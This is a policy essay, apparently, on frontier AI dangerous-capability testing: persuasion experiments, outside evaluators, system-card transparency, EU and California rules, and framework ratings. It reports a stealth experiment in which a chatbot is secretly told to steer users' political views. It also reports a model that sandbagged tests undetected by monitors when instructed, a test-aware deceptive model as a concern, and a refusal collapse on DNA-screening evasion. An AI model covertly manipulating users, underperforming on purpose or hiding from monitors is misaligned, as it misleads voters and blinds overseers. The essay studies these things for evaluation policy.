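If 40,000 people in an election with 10 million votes switched from the winner to the loser, the gap would change by 80,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. That would overturn a result of 50.3% to 49.7%, where the gap is 60,000. A test that measured the effect on one user at a time would detect almost no effect.

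Open persuasion would have a much larger effect on each person, but the company would have to reach them first. With an effect of 21 percentage points per conversation, it would need conversations with about 190,000 of the 4 million users, or just under 5%, to change as many votes.

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. Given the confidence interval from the stealth experiment, the result could be anything from 64,000 votes shifted against the campaign's aim to 148,000 shifted in its favor. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people have firmer views. A campaign this large would also leave evidence in millions of conversations, so somebody might expose it before the vote.

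### Do the experiments justify leaving persuasion out?

The two experiments weaken the possible argument that OpenAI was right to stop tracking persuasion because nobody can measure it. Both randomly assigned thousands of people and produced clear estimates of how much a conversation changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can, so the risk goes beyond AI doing a good canvasser's work at lower cost.

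The stealth experiment offers a better defence, because it suggests that the main obstacle to mass persuasion is getting people into a persuasive conversation, which a more capable model doesn't necessarily make easier. The influence operations that Anthropic found are consistent with this. Most of their content drew little or no real engagement, and they reached their largest audiences through state broadcasters that already had listeners.

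But the stealth experiment covered only one route, in which a company secretly steers its own users. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each US election cycle, and AI could openly converse with the people who reply. The fading of the effect is also only partly reassuring, because even if opinions drift back within months, a country can't easily undo an election held in the meantime.

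The experiments support keeping persuasion apart from risks such as biological weapons, since neither showed an effect resembling a sudden catastrophe, but persuasion should still be tested. A test of persuasive skill alone would have limited use, because models have already beaten the experts. Developers would also need to estimate how often a model could use that skill. Velez and colleagues did this by replaying participants' earlier conversations with the stealth instruction switched on and counting how often the chatbot raised basic income. A developer could do the same with a sample of past conversations before releasing a new model.

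Google is closer to this position than OpenAI. Google DeepMind added its exploratory manipulation threshold in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) described a test that randomly assigns people to a model that steers them openly, a model with no explicit instruction to do so, or no AI. The test compares the groups' attitudes and behaviour, and measures how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

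### The case for a short list

Testers have limited time, so adding scenarios to S′ leaves less time for elicitation on each one, and E′ shrinks. A team with twelve weeks before a release can spend four weeks on each of three harms, or less than two weeks on each of seven. If one of the three harms could kill millions of people, testing it shallowly might be a worse mistake than not testing for dating fraud.

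Developers also have other ways to deal with smaller harms. Anthropic leaves harms short of catastrophe to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. Usage rules can cover a harm as soon as somebody notices it, whereas a good test for a dangerous capability may take months to build.

Usage rules work mainly after release, and a fixed list of threats can't include one that nobody has described. Google acknowledges this problem by saying it keeps looking for further areas of severe risk.

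A short list also gives a few companies a lot of power to decide which harms matter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). Treating persuasion as a minor harm is such a judgement, because it depends on how much weight to give a fair election compared with deaths and financial losses.

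### Looking for harms that are not on the list

The closest published example of testing beyond the usual list is Anthropic's September 2026 work on surveillance and conventional weapons. Its researchers chose the tests partly because the company had already caught people misusing Claude in these ways.

In one test, models had to work out where photographs were taken from the pictures alone. Mythos Preview's median error across 6,000 photographs was 37 kilometres. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, had a median error of 151 kilometres in an earlier study, although they saw different images and could look around the scene. In another test, models tried to find people's homes from a week of their posts. For 135 of the 1,697 people, at least one of the six models came within a kilometre of the home, though about 23 of these were probably lucky guesses.

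The weapons tests took place entirely in simulation, where models wrote software to guide small drones. In the main test, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 20% of its attempts, compared with 13% for Mythos Preview and 10% for Mythos 5. No model could consistently handle the hardest conditions. Both Mythos models did better than Opus 5 at working out where photographs were taken, so a model that is weaker in one dangerous area can be stronger in another. Comparing models on biology or hacking could therefore mislead a developer about harms it hasn't tested.

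These tests added to the list, but they were not an open-ended search, since Anthropic already knew what to look for. They also came after the misuse had begun. In one of the weapons cases, a group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic shut down the group's accounts.

In an open-ended test, the treasure hunt's organisers would give volunteers the chatbot and offer a prize for the worst way to spoil the hunt. Somebody might then think of the fake token. Such a test has no fixed tasks, so the organisers couldn't easily compare two chatbots or set a threshold, and they wouldn't know when to stop looking.

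One way to estimate how much they had missed would be to use two independent teams. Biologists use a similar method to count animals they can't all catch. Suppose one team finds 12 ways to spoil the hunt, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's ideas, so it probably found about half of all the ideas there are:

$$\text{Estimated total} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

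Together the teams found 16 different ideas, which suggests that about four are still missing. The number missing could be much higher, because people with similar backgrounds tend to think of the same things, and that overlap makes the list look more complete than it is. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the missing ideas are.

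## Can outsiders check what the tests show?

Suppose the organisers of the treasure hunt announce that this year's clues are safe because their chatbot solved thirteen of twenty test clues. A visitor can't tell whether that score is reassuring. The test clues might have been harder than the real ones, and the chatbot might have had one attempt at each or ten. The visitor may also not know that veteran hunters solve about fifteen.

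AI developers publish their test results in documents called system cards, model cards or model reports. A reader needs at least five kinds of information to judge whether a test came close to measuring the maximum harm a model could enable.

| Information | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Example tasks | Whether the test resembles the harm |
| Elicitation conditions, such as tools, computing budget and refusals | Whether an attacker could get more out of the model |
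| Number of attempts | Whether the score is an average or a best case |
| Human baseline | Whether the score is high or low |
| The result that would have changed the developer's mind | Whether the developer could have reached any other conclusion |

The last item is easy to overlook. Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot could solve the hunt. If the organisers would call the clues safe 95% of the time with a capable chatbot and 99% of the time with an incapable one, their announcement should lower the visitor's estimate only to about 19%. If they had committed in advance to a rule that reduced the 95% to 10% and left the 99% unchanged, the same announcement should lower the estimate to about 2.5%.

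### Three model reports from 2025

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers all five items in the table. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

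Some of the criteria are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to compare. At least one report met 16 of these at least partly, but the reports met fewer for any single test. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for a test, and Anthropic met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. No company gave an example question, full details of its elicitation, or a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusion.

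These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so o3 looked no better at virology troubleshooting. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio later ran the version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the version it used but hadn't explained how the choice might affect the result, although SecureBio didn't publish its recommendation until after the o3 report came out.

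Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning.

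The three companies were among the most open at the time, and they wrote their reports before STREAM existed. The comparison left out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a report on a bad test could meet every criterion.

### Did the results support the companies' conclusions?

In June 2025, critics argued that the results in these reports mostly didn't support the companies' safety claims. OpenAI said o3 was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but had not reached that level. Yet o3 matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and OpenAI did not explain why those scores put the model below that level.

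Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Opus 4. The comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, since a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. Anthropic had said when discussing an earlier model that one set of biology questions was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. It reported Claude 4's scores on the same set without repeating that caveat.

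The critics also showed that a score can depend heavily on how attempts are counted. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. A reader who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated what the model could do for a persistent user.

The companies may still have been right about their models. A model can beat experts on a quiz and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory, as Active Site's trial later suggested. But a company that relies on this argument has to state it, and the critics pointed out that explaining how to interpret a score takes very little effort. Better elicitation and real accountability would take more.

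The critics also doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much. A good counterexample came in August 2026, when OpenAI responded to Astra by pausing some training because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

### What has improved since then

Developers now publish much of what the 2025 reports lacked, though not consistently. Readers of those reports often had to guess which tests mattered. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to decide whether the model was High or Critical from those it ran only for information.

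*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) shows that OpenAI also describes its new biology tests in some detail. In one test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI says it included the test to learn whether a model could help researchers choose what to investigate. Readers learned less than this about Anthropic's 33 questions in 2025, though OpenAI's description still doesn't include an example question.

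OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-6 Astra also has a public change log. In September, OpenAI corrected scores on a medical benchmark after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. Similar mistakes probably affect tests of dangerous capabilities too, and readers benefit when companies correct them openly.

Anthropic reported the number of attempts, the time and token limits, and people's scores for the RNA task it gave Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the limits were public, MCNAIR, the model's outside reviewer, could argue that they were too low.

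Google DeepMind has become better at explaining how it chooses scenarios. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, from the generation before its current Gemini 4 models, the company said it drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It prioritised scenarios using rough estimates of harm, which it called "highly uncertain". The company now puts its full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards, according to its frontier safety page.

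The most persistent gap is that outsiders can't tell what result would change a developer's mind. OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for several tests, but its Safety Advisory Group can weigh other evidence. For its decision about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mainly on experts' judgement of the model's ideas and planning, and a reader can't tell what those experts would have had to report to change the decision.

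### Who tests the models from outside?

A system card contains only what the developer chooses to publish, so readers also need assessments from people with independent access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, said that outside assessments, where companies consider them appropriate, can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise.

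Outside testing has expanded quickly since September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both now have embedded evaluators, who work inside the company instead of only receiving a model to test.

| Arrangement | Who chooses what to test | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, though it has often reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports | Similar to an employee's | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |
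| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Assessors, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Depends on the agreed scope | Assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Several versions, including one without biological safeguards | SecureBio published its own report |
| AISI | AISI, which builds its own cyber ranges | Models with cyber safeguards off, in its range tests | AISI publishes its own reports |
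| US voluntary cyber tests | US government | Developers decide whether to take part | Unclear |

METR's access is the deepest of these. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six people at the company and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

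OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, and two organisations that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI has to agree to the scope, so an assessor that wanted to look for an unlisted harm might first have to persuade the company that the search was worthwhile.

AISI has more control over scenarios because it builds its own. It designed Zero Energy and published the results itself, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. OpenAI notes that AISI also tested alignment externally for the GPT-6 Astra card. But AISI depends on developers for early access, which could easily be interrupted. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI.

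The US government finished its own testing framework in August 2026, under an executive order from June. The tests measure models' hacking ability before wide release, and companies can decline to take part, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework covers only cyberattacks, not harms such as surveillance or manipulation.

Most of this work covers areas that developers already test. It can extend E′, because outsiders use different tools and methods, and it can reveal mistakes. It adds fewer new scenarios to S′.

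### What SecureBio found in three weeks

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of what outsiders can find. SecureBio received the model on October 26, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes four approaches: knowledge questions, long tasks the model does by itself, a test of refusals, and questioning by virology experts. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose the methods.

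The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about the same on an updated version that is harder to pass using shortcuts, which is evidence that the high score didn't come from shortcuts. Without biological safeguards, the model scored 69.8% on a task that involves evading the checks DNA suppliers make on orders, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

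Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate classifiers to block such requests. The most important finding was that, with the classifiers off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA task, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although the same help could work for the dangerous sequence. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

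SecureBio could tell that refusals had collapsed because it had run the same test on earlier models. The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so a tester who saw only those versions would have missed the collapse. But an attacker who got past the classifiers, or a trusted user for whom OpenAI had switched them off, could have benefited from it.

The finding concerned a safeguard, and three weeks is a short time to look for the limit of a model's ability. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the US think tank IAPS, argues that outside evaluators, including the US government's CAISI, don't have enough time or access for rigorous tests.

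Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. It argues that a deceptive model could recognise a test, appear harmless in it, and behave differently after release. OpenAI's results give some support to this concern. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. The model was following instructions, so this does not show that it would do the same without being told to.

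### Why access is not evidence

An evaluator with full access may still be unable to show others what it saw. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluators' access produces useful results.

When METR assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

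In November, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full version because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was measuring. But not even elected legislators can examine the evidence, so the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is more independent, though the public still depends on METR's expertise and judgement.

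Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Other evaluators can rerun a benchmark like SecureBio's if they get the same versions of a model, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis of its confidential research data.

Funding can also affect an evaluator's independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake might hesitate to publish a finding that would delay a release.

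Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Government institutes have started to develop guidance on evaluation more broadly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued its first joint guidance in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). AISI, a member, hopes such guidance will make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

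### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now cover developers' tests directly. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The table compares the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, with SB 53 as enacted that September.

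| Question | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms does it name? | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation | Expert-level help with such weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control |
| Must developers look for other harms? | Yes | No |
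| Who writes the scenarios? | The developer | The developer, if it uses them |
| How hard must testers push the model? | At least as hard as the attackers in the scenario could, using state-of-the-art methods | No standard |
| Must outsiders test the model? | Usually, with exceptions | No, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors |

Neither requires developers to measure the maximum harm across all scenarios, actors and methods. Both start from named risks, though the EU code comes much closer to covering the worst case. It requires developers to look for risks beyond the four it names and to include open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected abilities. It also requires every signatory to assess manipulation risk, for which OpenAI and Anthropic set no threshold.

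The code's rule on elicitation has the same weakness as OpenAI's approach. It requires E′ to include whatever the actors in A′ could do, but lets the developer choose those actors.

SB 53 gives developers more freedom. A company has to describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish summaries of its risk assessments, but the law doesn't specify how much computing power or how many attempts a test should use. The law defines catastrophic risk as the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a test designed around it could leave out attacks in which skilled hackers closely direct a model.

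Neither the EU code nor SB 53 guarantees that the public will see the evidence. The EU code requires developers to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model's release and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but only recommends publishing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could threaten public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can.

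California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own safety framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by promising a specific number of attempts than by promising "appropriate" tests.

### Ratings of developers' frameworks

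In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, based partly on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
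|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median by copying commitments that its competitors had already made, so the low scores don't just reflect unsolved scientific problems. Copying would help least in analysing and evaluating risks, the area closest to dangerous capability testing. Even the best practices there would have earned only 39%, which suggests that companies can't fix their weaknesses in that area simply by copying each other.

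Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because companies used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. They suggested that companies publish change logs with reasons, so that outsiders could tell a sensible correction from a lower standard. Since the ratings, Anthropic has revised its framework several times and Google revised its own in April 2026, which makes such logs even more important.

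Because of those revisions, the scores no longer describe the two companies' current frameworks, although OpenAI is still using the version it published in April 2025. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A developer could have run thorough tests that its framework didn't mention, or promised thorough tests and then run out of time to do them before a release.
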